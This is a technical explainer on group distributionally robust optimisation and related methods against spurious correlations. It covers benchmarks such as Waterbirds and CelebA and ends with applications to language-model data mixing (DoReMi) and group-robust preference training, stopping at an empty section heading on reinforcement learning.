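Equal weights account for most of the improvement on the two image datasets. Group DRO leads equal weights by a further 5.6 points on CelebA, but this is inconclusive because the two results have standard errors of 2.8 and 2.3 points. Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune, the group adjustment. The difference between the methods is clear only on MultiNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal weights overemphasised the rare group. Group DRO can avoid this because it shifts weight away from a group once that group's loss falls below the others.

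The proof that suitable fixed weights exist for convex losses uses the game between learner and adversary. If the set of parameters is also bounded, the game has a *saddle point*, which is a model $\theta^*$ and weights $q^*$ such that neither player gains by changing only their own choice. The learner can't improve on $\theta^*$ while the weights stay at $q^*$, so $\theta^*$, the robust model, minimises the risk under those fixed weights.

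Without convexity, a saddle point may not exist. A choice among three models shows why the proof then fails, as in Sagawa and colleagues' two-point example:

| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With weights $w$ and $1-w$ on the two groups, the average losses are $1-w$ for A, 0.6 for B and $w$ for C. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at most 0.5, so A or C always has a lower average loss than B. No fixed weights make B the minimiser, although it is the most robust single model.

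### Why weights can lose their effect

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) make a more general argument against reweighting. They consider any method that repeatedly minimises a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change from step to step. These methods include ERM, importance weighting and group DRO.

When gradient descent trains a linear model with more parameters than training examples on squared error, each step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. Weighting the examples differently changes only those multiples. If no input is a linear combination of the others, only one model that can be reached this way from a given starting point fits all the data. So all methods that start from the same point and reach zero training error end at the same model.

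In this example, the training set has three photographs of birds on land. Two show landbirds, with a target of 1, and one shows a waterbird, with a target of −1. The model has five input features. The first is the background, which is 1 for land. The second is a faint sign of the bird's type, 0.25 for a landbird and −0.25 for a waterbird. The other three allow memorisation, because each is 1 for a different training photograph and 0 for all others. All parameters start at zero.

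A new waterbird on land should get a negative output. For the rows with a penalty, the objective also includes the sum of the squared parameters:

| Training | Output for a new waterbird on land |
|---|---|
| ERM or group DRO, no penalty | +0.067 |
| ERM, penalty | +0.094 |
| Group DRO, penalty | +0.020 |
| Group DRO, penalty and group adjustment with $C=0.4$ | −0.011 |
| ERM, no penalty, one landbird photograph removed | −0.111 |

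Without a penalty, the background contributes 0.213 to the output and the bird's type subtracts 0.147, whatever the weights. The penalty makes ERM slightly worse, as in the experiments. Group DRO does better, but it equalises the training losses without accounting for the generalisation gap, so the waterbird gets only about 45% of the weight. The group adjustment raises this to just over half, which makes the output negative. If the penalty is a thousand times weaker, ERM and unadjusted group DRO both give about +0.067 again.

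Zhai and colleagues prove that the penalty also has to be strong in wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. With squared error, if the regularised network's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a term of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. A penalty that leaves the training fit almost perfect therefore has little effect.

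When a linear classifier is trained with the logistic loss, a two-class form of cross-entropy, its parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges. The decision boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest training examples of each class, so its position depends on where those examples are, not on how heavily they are weighted.

These theorems cover linear models and very wide, fully connected networks trained indefinitely, so they don't apply to early stopping. The 17-point gain on Waterbirds under standard training shows that a real network may not follow them closely. *Contextures* (2025) restates the argument and extends it to gradient descent with momentum, but still requires the training loss to reach zero.

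Zhai and colleagues suggest more data, better pretraining or a different loss function. For example, a loss can require a wider margin between the decision boundary and examples from small groups, which changes the final model even when that model fits all the training data.

### Throwing data away

The last row of the bird example suggests a simple remedy. Removing a landbird photograph balances the two kinds of bird, and the background no longer helps to predict the label. The model can still memorise every photograph, but training leads it to a different solution.

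Idrissi and colleagues tested this on real data. Their *subsampling* method cuts every group to the size of the smallest and then runs ERM. It keeps only 224 of the 4,795 photographs in Waterbirds. They compared it with ERM on all the data, equal sampling of the groups, and group DRO, and tried each method with 50 random combinations of settings per dataset. They also included CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions a demographic identity.

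The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The last column is the average over the four datasets when the methods could use neither early stopping nor a strong ℓ2 penalty:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
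| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as equal sampling, while subsampling averages 82.2%. Subsampling trained about seven times faster than group DRO and hardly needs regularisation: without it, subsampling loses 1.5 points, while group DRO loses 10.3.

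Group DRO beat ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, but by only 1.6 and 7.2 points with Idrissi and colleagues' more extensive tuning. Much of the original advantage therefore came from how little tuning ERM had received. The more extensive tuning used group labels in the validation set to choose the best settings for every method, so even ERM benefited from some group information.

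MultiNLI remains the dataset that best supports using group DRO. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn much more than the spurious correlation to do well. Subsampling removes the correlation but discards 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this does more harm than good, whereas group DRO can correct a mild correlation while using every example.

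*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why removing data can help. It studies maximum-margin linear classifiers on heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are fairly common. A large group is likely to contain more extreme examples than a small one, and these can push the decision boundary into the small group's region. Cutting all groups to the same size makes the boundary more symmetrical.

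### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned what birds look like. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network with ERM on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test set but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data.

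*Deep feature reweighting* first trains the whole network by ERM. It then discards the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and trains a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. Training only the last layer is logistic regression, a convex problem, and takes minutes even for large datasets.

| Dataset | Group DRO, worst group | Last-layer retraining, worst group |
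|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 69.9% | 70.1% |

The results are close, again except on MultiNLI. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the retraining used the validation data, which for Waterbirds includes well over 100 waterbirds on land, against 56 in the training set. The group DRO figures for the first three datasets are also identical to those of Sagawa and colleagues, so they probably don't come from a new run under the same conditions.

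Last-layer retraining can help even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the benefit comes mainly from a better balance of groups in the held-out data, which some methods create indirectly by balancing the classes or giving more weight to examples the network gets wrong. Without better balance, retraining on unseen data did not improve on ERM. They had expected to explain the benefit by the way a network's features cluster during training, but their experiments did not support this.

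*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) combines last-layer retraining with weights for individual training examples. The method estimates how each example's weight affects the worst group and adjusts the weights accordingly. Its worst-group accuracy was on average 1.0 point higher than that of the best earlier method using the same number of group labels.

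Retraining the last layer can work only if the earlier layers have learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle, the network did not learn features good enough to recognise the vehicle accurately. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy yet leave the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

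## Missing, wrong and overlapping group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example to compute each group's loss. It usually needs group labels on the validation set too, to choose settings such as the stopping time. It doesn't need them on test examples. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, point out that training a separate model for each group isn't an option when test examples have no group labels, because nobody would know which model to apply.

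Using the method therefore involves labelling work. For CelebA, someone has to label 182,637 photographs across the training and validation sets. For toxic comments, someone has to record every demographic identity that a comment mentions. The user also has to know which attributes matter, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that groups get smaller as the number of spurious features grows. For example, two classes and five yes-or-no features make 64 groups.

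### Protecting every large subset

One substitute protects every subset of the data above a chosen size, so that no group needs a name. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. In the language of the earlier game, the adversary reweights single examples, and none of the $n$ examples may get a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$:

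$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{with } 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.8 and 2.0, which average 0.6. With $\alpha=0.2$ no weight can exceed 0.5, so the adversary puts half the weight on each of the last two examples, and the CVaR is 1.9. No group of two or more of these examples can have a higher average loss. For instance, a group made up of the examples with losses 0.4 and 2.0 has an average loss of 1.2. In general, *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that CVaR is an upper bound on the worst-group risk when $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share of the data.

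The bound can be very loose. With the 0–1 loss and $\alpha=0.05$, CVaR is 78% for model A from the opening example and 100% for model B, whose worst-group error is only 8%. CVaR therefore ranks A above B, as did the reweighting of single examples that Hu and colleagues studied. The ranking may differ with cross-entropy, but CVaR still cannot distinguish a badly served group from scattered hard examples.

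### Finding groups inside a trained network

If a network's features had the same distribution on two groups of the same class, its accuracy on both would be the same too. So a large gap in accuracy implies that the features separate the groups to some degree. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, build a method called GEORGE on this observation:

1. Train a network by ERM on the ordinary class labels.
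2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, after compressing them to fewer dimensions. The method sets the number of clusters automatically and then looks for small clusters it may have missed.
3. Train a new network by group DRO with the clusters as groups, and keep the epoch with the best worst-cluster accuracy on the validation set.

No stage of the method uses group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true group labels reached 89.3% on CelebA.

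The paper's headline gain of up to 22 points comes from a variant of the Waterbirds experiment, in which accuracy rose from 60.7% to 83.3%. In the main comparison, Sohoni and colleagues reweighted the validation set to match the training proportions. In the variant they left it unweighted, so birds on unusual backgrounds, which were far more common there than in the training set, had more influence on which epoch to keep. GEORGE received no group labels in the variant, but whoever balanced the validation set knew the groups.

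The result also depends on which features are clustered. In CelebA, blond men made up only 14% of the cluster that best matched them. Clustering the features of a large pretrained image network instead raised this to 93%, and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. On the other datasets, GEORGE did better with its own features. Sohoni and colleagues leave an automatic way of choosing between the two to future work.

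Clustering can reveal where a model does badly even when retraining doesn't help. In a dataset of skin lesions, about half the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to recognise. A network's overall AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, was 0.957. It fell to 0.922 on images without a patch, and to 0.875 when the only benign lesions included were those that had needed a biopsy. Clustering picked out the biopsy cases in 70% of runs, but group DRO didn't noticeably improve either of the lower scores, even with the true group labels.

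### Training again on the mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler method to find the same examples. It first trains a network by ERM and stops early, before the network has memorised the exceptions. It then collects the training examples that this network gets wrong, repeats each of them a fixed number of times in the training set, and trains a second network by ERM on the enlarged set.

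On Waterbirds, the mistakes include 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). This group makes up 19% of the roughly 257 mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. When Liu and colleagues swapped each mistake for a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the gain comes almost entirely from the mix of groups rather than the particular photographs.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. All four methods used group labels in the validation set for tuning, but only group DRO used them in training:

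| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. CVaR also raises the weight of high-loss examples but gains much less. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to CVaR changing which examples it selects at every step. On Waterbirds, the high-loss examples it selected sometimes included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. JTT also did worse when they updated its list of mistakes during the second training run. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs and 77.1% with one every 10.

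JTT depends heavily on the validation labels. When it was tuned for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both worse than ERM in the table. But it doesn't need many labels. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 photographs, was enough to reach 86.9%, while a twentieth gave 76.0%.

The comparison with ERM also makes JTT look better than it is. Idrissi and colleagues tuned plain ERM more extensively, also using validation group labels, and it came within two points of JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA. JTT might gain from such tuning too, but the validation labels may account for most of its advantage on these two datasets.

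### Spreading a few group labels further

Anyone who has labelled some validation examples can also use them to train a classifier that guesses the groups of the training examples. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, do this but keep the classifier's probabilities instead of its single best guess. Their method, PG-DRO, suits ambiguous cases such as a landbird photographed on a shoreline. If the classifier gives water a probability of 0.6, the photograph counts 0.6 towards landbirds on water and 0.4 towards landbirds on land. With $p_{ig}$ as the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, the training loss of the group is

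$$\hat R_g(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i p_{ig}\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i p_{ig}},$$

and the rest is group DRO with the usual group adjustment, which uses $\sum_i p_{ig}$ as the size of the group.

PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% on CelebA with group labels for 5% of the validation set, or 988 photographs. Group DRO reached 88.7% with all 182,637 labels, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so the two methods performed about equally well. On Waterbirds, PG-DRO reached 89.2% with labels for 5% of the validation set, or about 60 photographs, compared with 90.7% for group DRO.

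Training with guessed group labels does not guarantee that a model will do well on the true groups. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) proposes a more cautious approach for data in which only some examples have a group label. It considers a set of possible group assignments for the remaining examples and trains against the worst of them. If the set contains the true assignment, training minimises an upper bound on the true group DRO loss.

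So by 2023 the gap to full group labels had closed on these two image datasets, provided that the user could name the spurious attribute and label a modest number of examples. It is still unsettled whether the gap has closed for methods that use no group labels at all. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the model's own uncertainty instead of group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes another method, GIC, as inferring the spurious attribute by comparing the training set with data that have a different mix of groups. But *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that JTT, last-layer retraining and two newer methods still use group-labelled validation data.

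### Groups without enough ordinary labels

Sometimes the groups are known but the correct answers are missing. A platform that filters harmful content may have hundreds of user groups but only enough human raters to label posts from a few of them. Awasthi, Kale and Pensia (2024), in *Semi-supervised Group DRO*, assume that for every sparsely labelled group there is a well-labelled group whose best model also does nearly as well as possible on the sparse one. Their algorithm uses that model to label the sparse group's unlabelled examples and then solves the minimax problem on all the groups.

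Linear prediction illustrates the point. In group 1 the answer is the input's component along an unknown direction, and in group 2 it is minus that component. Group 3 follows one of these two rules, but its inputs are $\sigma$ times as large. If $\sigma=10$, the best worst-group squared error is about 3.3. Ignoring group 3 leads to a prediction of zero everywhere, which gives an error of 100 on group 3. Group 3 has few labelled examples, and fitting them directly also fails unless there are about as many of them as input dimensions. But once the model has learned the direction from the other two groups, a single labelled example is enough to tell which rule group 3 follows.

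Rittler and Chaudhuri instead let the learner choose which examples to have labelled. Standard methods of this kind, known as *active learning*, label only inputs on which the remaining candidate models disagree, because the models' errors are identical everywhere else. This is enough to rank models on one distribution, but it can fail for the worst of several groups. Suppose two models disagree on half of each group, with these error rates:

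| Model | Group 1, where they disagree | Group 2, where they disagree | Group 1 overall | Group 2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 25% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| D | 34% | 0% | 17% | 25% |

Where models C and D disagree, C has the lower worst-group error. But both are always right on the rest of group 1 and wrong half the time on the rest of group 2, so D has the lower worst-group error overall. Rittler and Chaudhuri therefore also label some examples from the region where the models agree. This takes few labels because all the models have the same error there, so only one model's error has to be estimated.

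### Outliers that look like a neglected group

CVaR and JTT use high losses to find neglected groups, but a wrong label also produces a high loss. Named groups give some protection against this. One mislabelled photograph among the 56 waterbirds on land has a weight of only 1/56 in that group's average loss, whereas CVaR gives it the largest weight any example can have.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR was slightly worse than ERM for the worst group, and its test accuracy fluctuated during training. They then repeatedly trained a model by ERM and removed the examples with the highest losses, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. On the remaining data, CVaR was accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made it unstable again, while ERM hardly changed. The label flips are better evidence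 than the removals, because the removed examples surely included some that were correct but difficult.

Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses at each step and applies CVaR to the rest. In the ten-example case, $\epsilon=0.1$ removes the example with a loss of 2.0. CVaR then averages over the worst fifth of the remaining nine, which is 1.8 examples, so its value falls from 1.9 to $(1.8+0.8\times0.6)/1.8\approx1.27$. DORO raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA and from 63.9% to 68.0% on CivilComments.

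If the discarded example belonged to a neglected group, though, DORO has removed the kind of example CVaR was meant to find. The smallest CelebA group in these experiments makes up about 0.8% of the data, so with $\epsilon$ = 1% DORO discards more examples than that group contains. As $\epsilon$ increased, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at $\epsilon$ = 0.5%. Finding that value required validation group labels. Zhai and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a model without them, but none was satisfactory.

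*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) limits the adversary so that it can't pick out arbitrary high-loss examples. JTT does about as well without label noise, but when some examples are mislabelled, it upweights those too.

### Groups that mix easy and hard cases

A correct group label can still be the wrong one to use if it covers groups with very different error rates. If the two groups in the opening example shared one label, model A's error on the combined group would be 3.9%, and group DRO would not detect the model's 40% error on the smaller part.

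Mixed groups can also work against each other. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, divided CelebA into two such groups:

| | Dark-haired men | Blond men | Dark-haired women | Blond women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 65,487 | 0 | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| Group 2 | 1,387 | 1,387 | 48,749 | 0 |

In group 1 every man has dark hair, and in group 2 every woman does. Raising the weight of group 2 gives the blond men more influence, but it also raises the weight of 35 dark-haired women for each blond man, and the model learns from them to associate women with dark hair. By these counts, putting about 69% of the weight on group 2 would make blond hair equally common among men and women, at 8%. Group DRO sets the weights by the groups' average losses, so nothing in the method favours that mixture.

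Its worst-group accuracy, measured on the usual four groups, fell from 88.2% to 46.0%, not far above ERM's 40.1%. A more natural division had the same effect in a dataset of abusive tweets. Grouping by the writer's dialect alone, instead of by dialect and label together, lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.8% to 36.2%, compared with 34.3% for ERM.

Zhou and colleagues respond by also reweighting examples within each group, giving more weight to those with high losses. This method reached 82.9% on CelebA with the mixed groups and 48.4% on the tweets. However, they still used the proper groups in the validation set to choose the settings. Weighting individual examples by their losses also brings back some of CVaR's vulnerability to wrong labels.

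### When one example belongs to several groups

Group DRO in its usual form assigns each example to one group, but an example can belong to several. A comment may mention both women and Muslims, for instance. Liu and colleagues evaluated models on 16 overlapping groups in CivilComments but had to train group DRO on four non-overlapping ones, defined by toxicity and whether a comment mentions any identity.

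*Multi-group learning*, which *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) credits to Rothblum and Yona (2021), allows overlaps and even infinitely many groups. All the data come from one distribution, and a group is a set of inputs. The predictor $f$ has to compete with the best model for each group separately:

$$R_g(f)\ \le\ \min_{h}R_g(h)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

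Suppose the best attainable errors on two groups are 5% and 30%, OPT is 30% and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The worst-case guarantee allows an error of up to 31% on each group, while the multi-group guarantee allows only 6% on the easier group.

It's possible that no model in the class achieves this, but some predictor always does, because the rule that picks the more likely label for each input has the lowest possible error on every set of inputs at once. In collaborative learning, no such rule exists when the same input has different labels in two groups. Here an input's groups can be determined from the input itself, even at test time, so the predictor can treat the groups differently.

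The data arrive as a mixed stream, so the number of examples needed depends on how rare the rarest group is. When that group has probability $\gamma$, $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ examples are enough for a finite class $\mathcal{H}$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor. If each group has a model that makes no errors on it, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon^2$ in this bound.

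Earlier algorithms that needed the fewest examples kept track of every pair of a group and a model. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) avoids this with an algorithm that only needs a subroutine for finding the best pair on weighted data. It uses about $(d_G+d)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d_G$ is the VC dimension of the collection of groups. However, $\varepsilon$ here limits each group's excess error multiplied by the group's probability. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, $\varepsilon=1\%$ allows any error rate within the group, and limiting the group's excess error to 5% requires $\varepsilon=0.05\%$.

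Some guarantees hold for any one group but not for all of them together. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) gives one that holds with probability $1-\delta$ for each group, which suits a user who will care about a single group but doesn't yet know which. With 50 groups and $\delta=5\%$, the method could fail on two or three groups in every run. Covering all groups at once takes somewhat more data. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) proves that even when every group has a perfect model, the largest error, again multiplied by the group's probability, can be of order $\frac{d}{n}\log\frac{n}{d}$ after $n$ examples. A rate of $1/n$ is possible for a group chosen without looking at the sample. With $d=1{,}000$ and a million examples, the logarithm is about 7.

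## Group DRO in language-model training

Large language models train in several stages. *Pretraining* teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Later stages use specialised text, people's choices between two responses, or problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers have applied group DRO at each of these stages, with different groups and different powers for the adversary:

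| Stage | Groups | What the adversary controls | Results for separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Ten topics | Each topic's weight in training | Perplexity on the smaller of two sources |
| Pretraining | 22 sources of text | Each source's share of a larger model's training data | Perplexity on every source |
| Preference training | Five countries | Each country's weight in training | Loss and accuracy for the worst country |
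| Reinforcement learning | Prompts of similar difficulty | Each group's weight, or the number of attempts per prompt | Worst-group accuracy in one small experiment |
| Fine-tuning against bias | Demographics, or clusters of sentences | Which losses count in training | Stereotype scores for three demographics |

The worst group is the main result only in preference training. Elsewhere the headline figures are mostly averages.

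### Topics and sources in pretraining

Most text has no topic label, so Oren and colleagues clustered sentences into ten topics by the words they contain. Their adversary can raise a topic's share of the training data by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. It starts with the topic that has had the highest loss so far, raises its share to the cap, and continues in order of decreasing loss until the shares add up to one. Suppose three topics have shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, in order of decreasing loss, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The first topic rises to 50%, the second gets the other 50%, and the third gets nothing. In practice, Oren and colleagues kept every topic at no less than a tenth of its usual weight.

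They tested this by mixing 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews with varying amounts of newswire. The number of review sentences stayed fixed, so any loss of performance on reviews came from the added news. When reviews made up 10% of the mixture, ordinary training gave a perplexity of 43 on new reviews. The method lowered this by 5.5 points, closing half the gap to the model trained only on reviews. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

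Grouping the sentences by topic was essential. When the adversary could pick single sentences instead of whole topics, perplexity rose above 80, because the worst cases could consist entirely of garbled sentences. But most of these tests used only reviews, and ordinary training still did better on common newswire sentences. The results show that the method protects a neglected source but does somewhat worse on the dominant one.

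Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source. Developers had often set these proportions by intuition, or by training many models and comparing them on particular tasks. DoReMi has three steps:

1. Train a small *reference model* in the ordinary way, on some initial mixture of sources.
2. Train a *proxy model* of the same size by group DRO, with the sources as groups, and record the average of the group weights over all training steps.
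3. Use these average weights as the sources' shares in the training data of a much larger model, and train that model in the ordinary way.

The robust model from step 2 is thrown away, and only the adversary's weights are kept. The adversary responds to excess loss, here the proxy model's loss minus the reference model's. Xie and colleagues calculate it for each token (a word or part of a word) and replace negative values with zero:

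$$\lambda_g=\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{j=1}^{N_g}\max\{\ell_{\text{proxy},j}-\ell_{\text{ref},j},\,0\},$$

where $N_g$ is the number of tokens from source $g$ in the current batch. If the proxy model's losses on two tokens are 3.0 and 1.0 and the reference model's are 2.0 and 1.5, the excess is $(1.0+0)/2=0.5$. The source weights then follow the usual multiplicative-weights update, with a step size of 1.

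If the reference model was trained on very little data from some source, its loss on that source may be high, and the proxy model can match that loss without learning much. Repeating the procedure, with the new weights as the next reference mixture, can correct this.

Xie and colleagues used two models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mixture for one with 8 billion. On The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, the share of general web pages from Common Crawl rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 points. The large model matched the default mixture's accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as the large model's full training run, so reaching that accuracy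 took about 46% of the original computation.

Perplexity fell on all 22 sources, even those given a much smaller share of the training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples, and so does text that is close to random, because an untrained model already predicts nearly at random. Training can then use more examples from sources between these extremes, and what the model learns from them may carry over to the rest.

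This is good evidence that the default mixture was wasteful, since performance improved on some sources without getting worse on any. It doesn't show that the new mixture is the best one for the worst-performing source. For neural networks, suitable fixed weights may not exist, and weights that suit a small model may not suit a large one. A proxy model with 1 billion parameters favoured a different collection of web pages, which suggests that there are several locally good mixtures.

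The gains also depend on the starting point. On the dataset used to train Google's GLaM model, one round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as giving every domain an equal share. After two rounds, it matched a mixture that GLaM's developers had tuned on downstream tasks, including those used in the test.

### Preferences that differ between groups

After pretraining, developers often train a model on *preference data*, in which a person has chosen the better of two responses to a prompt. The usual approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a *reward model* that predicts these choices and then trains the language model to score highly on it. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model. If $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one, its loss is

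$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability before preference training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one.

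Minimising the average of this loss favours whichever group supplied most of the data. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, presented at a conference in 2024, minimise the largest group average instead:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x_g,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}\big[\ell(\pi;x_g,y_w,y_l)\big].$$

$D_g$ is the preference data from group $g$, and $x_g$ is the prompt with the group's name or description added. The model can therefore give two groups different answers to the same question, so it doesn't have to compromise when they disagree. A model trained by ordinary group DRO can't do this unless the input reveals the group.

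Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for a model flexible enough to represent any behaviour, maximising the worst group's reward gives the same solution as maximising the average, because each group has its own prompts. The worst-group objective makes a difference when the model has to learn the preferences from limited data, and groups with few or difficult examples compete with the others for the same parameters.

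The training algorithm alternates between the group weights and the model:

1. Pick a group with probability equal to its share of the data, and draw one comparison from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell/p_g}$, where $p_g$ is that share, and renormalise all the weights.
3. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the new weight divided by $p_g$.

Dividing by $p_g$ makes up for drawing small groups less often. In the main experiment, 309 of the 2,539 examples came from China and 712 from Japan. The algorithm therefore picks China in 12% of steps and multiplies its losses by 8.2, and picks Japan in 28% of steps and multiplies its losses by 3.6.

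That experiment used Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, and survey questions on politics, religion and technology, with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Ramesh and colleagues replaced the logarithmic loss with a squared one, which is less prone to overfitting. Averaged over five runs, the robust version of the method had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on its worst-performing country than the non-robust version, and its losses were more even across countries. The two countries that gained weight during training were the ones on which the model was least accurate at the start.

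This is direct evidence of more uniform performance, but on a narrow measure. The preferred response was always a country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. A country split 51–49 on a question therefore counts the same as one split 90–10, and the objective does not protect minorities within a country. Ramesh and colleagues also report that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are equal in size and difficulty, and that minimax training often lowers performance on average or for the best group.

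*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, keeps the reward models. As Ramesh and colleagues describe it, the method learns a reward function for each subpopulation and then trains a policy that is robust across all of them. This makes each group's preferences explicit, but it requires fitting several reward models, and any errors in them affect the policy. Comparing rewards between groups also requires a common scale. Choices between two responses reveal only the difference in their rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards fits its data equally well but can change which group counts as worst.

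Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) later tested Ramesh and colleagues' method in *FinRegQA-EU*, fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 359 preference pairs about European financial regulation. On 100 new questions, the group-robust method raised the average score from three AI judges by 0.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.11 for ordinary DPO. The two methods scored the same on citing the right regulations. The difference in judge scores is too small to rank the methods, and we can't tell from the averages whether the worst group of questions improved.

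### Difficulty groups in reinforcement learning

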